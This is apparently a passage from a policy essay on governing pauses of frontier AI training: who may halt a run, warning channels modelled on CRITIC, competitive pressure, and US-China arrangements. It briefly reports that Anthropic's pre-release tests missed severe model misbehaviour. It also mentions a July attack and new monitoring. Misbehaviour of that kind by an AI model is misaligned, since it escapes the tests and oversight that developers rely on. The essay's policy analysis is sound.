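Under Hastings-Woodhouse's protocol, one worried engineer could have overruled the on-call team on 27 June. Designating a colleague to carry out pause orders might also have prevented the confusion of 20 September. When OpenAI published its technical report in August, it was still working out who may pause an activity or approve resuming it.

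To reduce the risk of sabotage, she also considers a milder version, in which staff could only request a pause and a compliance team would review the request quickly. The September incident is a good argument against it, because the review was the slow part. A short automatic halt would have delayed one OpenAI training run by a few hours.

Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that warnings that must reach a head of government go through a system modelled on CRITIC, which the United States uses for urgent intelligence. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time such reports took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Officials still practise with it, aiming to deliver a message in under ten minutes, and nine governments could run the same drill.

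Besides its provisions for emergencies, her protocol would require the project to get a supermajority of the board at fixed checkpoints: before and after the main phase of training, before staff use the model internally, and whenever it gets access to new systems. She thinks nobody can yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than today's, which makes long pauses likely. A company with rivals would find such pauses hard to accept.

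### Competition as a cost of stopping

Axios reports that in February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause training if its models became more capable than it could control. Its policy no longer commits it to pausing if it lacks a significant lead. Anthropic argues that a careful developer that stops alone may leave the field to less careful ones. Hastings-Woodhouse noted in 2025 that an earlier version of the policy let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a less cautious developer was overtaking it.

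In August, OpenAI announced its pause, while Anthropic said its most capable models would not need one if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) observes that this difference could put the two companies on different release schedules just as both prepared to sell shares to the public. The difference was smaller in practice, because Anthropic also held back its higher-risk RL for several weeks at around the same time.

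The direct costs of stopping look modest for companies of this size. Experts told Fortune that the computing power used to investigate the July attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. The new monitoring adds about 20% to the cost of running the monitored models. Lost time probably matters more. If the nearest Chinese company is six months behind, as Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025, a two-week pause uses up about a thirteenth of the lead.

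OpenAI halted work twice in three months without any promise that its rivals would do the same, so competition does not rule out short halts. But both halts followed embarrassing incidents and were brief, so they are poor evidence that a company would stop alone for a year.

Anthropic says a company can slow down by itself, but slowing the whole industry needs governments and a way to verify that everyone complies. It also wants the mechanism for an industry-wide slowdown to be lawful, presumably because competitors who agree to delay their products could break competition law. Anthropic gave a further reason in September, when it admitted that its pre-release tests had not warned it of misbehaviour this severe.

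That month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for the industry to pace its progress together. The Brussels Times lists Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind among his supporters, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia among his opponents. Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. According to ETV Bharat, he pointed out that Meta had already delayed a model over safety and security concerns. This is a fair point about companies that are willing to stop, but voluntary delays offer no protection against a company that refuses to.

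President Trump objected that the US was "leading China by a lot" and would not be "putting on brakes", as Condon reports. Beijing had nearly the opposite complaint about Amodei's proposal, which he had combined with tighter export controls to keep the lead of democracies as large as possible. China's foreign ministry dismissed his essay as fearmongering, and a state newspaper compared it to a Cold War playbook. A slowdown that binds both countries would preserve the American lead, so China has good reason to refuse those terms, much as the Soviet Union did when Baruch asked it to give up its veto first. If the slowdown bound only American companies, China could catch up.

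### What governments have set up so far

The US and China have no arrangement that can halt a training run. In September, the two governments agreed to create a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. VOA (2026) reported on 16 November that the channel was not yet operating and the two sides still relied mostly on direct contact between senior officials. Trump and Xi Jinping were due to meet in Shenzhen on 19 November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks there would cover how to give such warnings and how to share methods of testing advanced models.

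A working channel would still be useful. Anthropic found its own incidents only after OpenAI disclosed one, and a Chinese developer might do the same. But a government can pass on only what it knows. Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, note that no federal law specifically requires American AI companies to report safety incidents to the government. The main federal testing agency has a budget of $15 million, about a sixth of its British counterpart's. In China, the government has broad authority over companies, but several agencies share it, and many of the best technical experts work at private institutes that cannot demand access to a company's models.

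China promoted the World AI Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body that came into being on 29 July. According to The Brussels Times, it focuses on open-source models and the Global South. Its voting rule would matter for a halt only if its members had given it authority over developers, and it is not known to have any. Openly released models would also be hard to halt, because anyone who has downloaded one can keep running it.

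Each government has more power over its own companies. Chinese officials have visited laboratories to discuss restricting the release of the most advanced models. In the US, the Defense Production Act lets the president direct supplies of important materials. Read literally, it might allow a ban on large training runs outside a government project, though Hastings-Woodhouse notes that experts dispute this. Either government might therefore be able to stop a dangerous run at home, but it would have to persuade the other government or use force to stop one in the other country.
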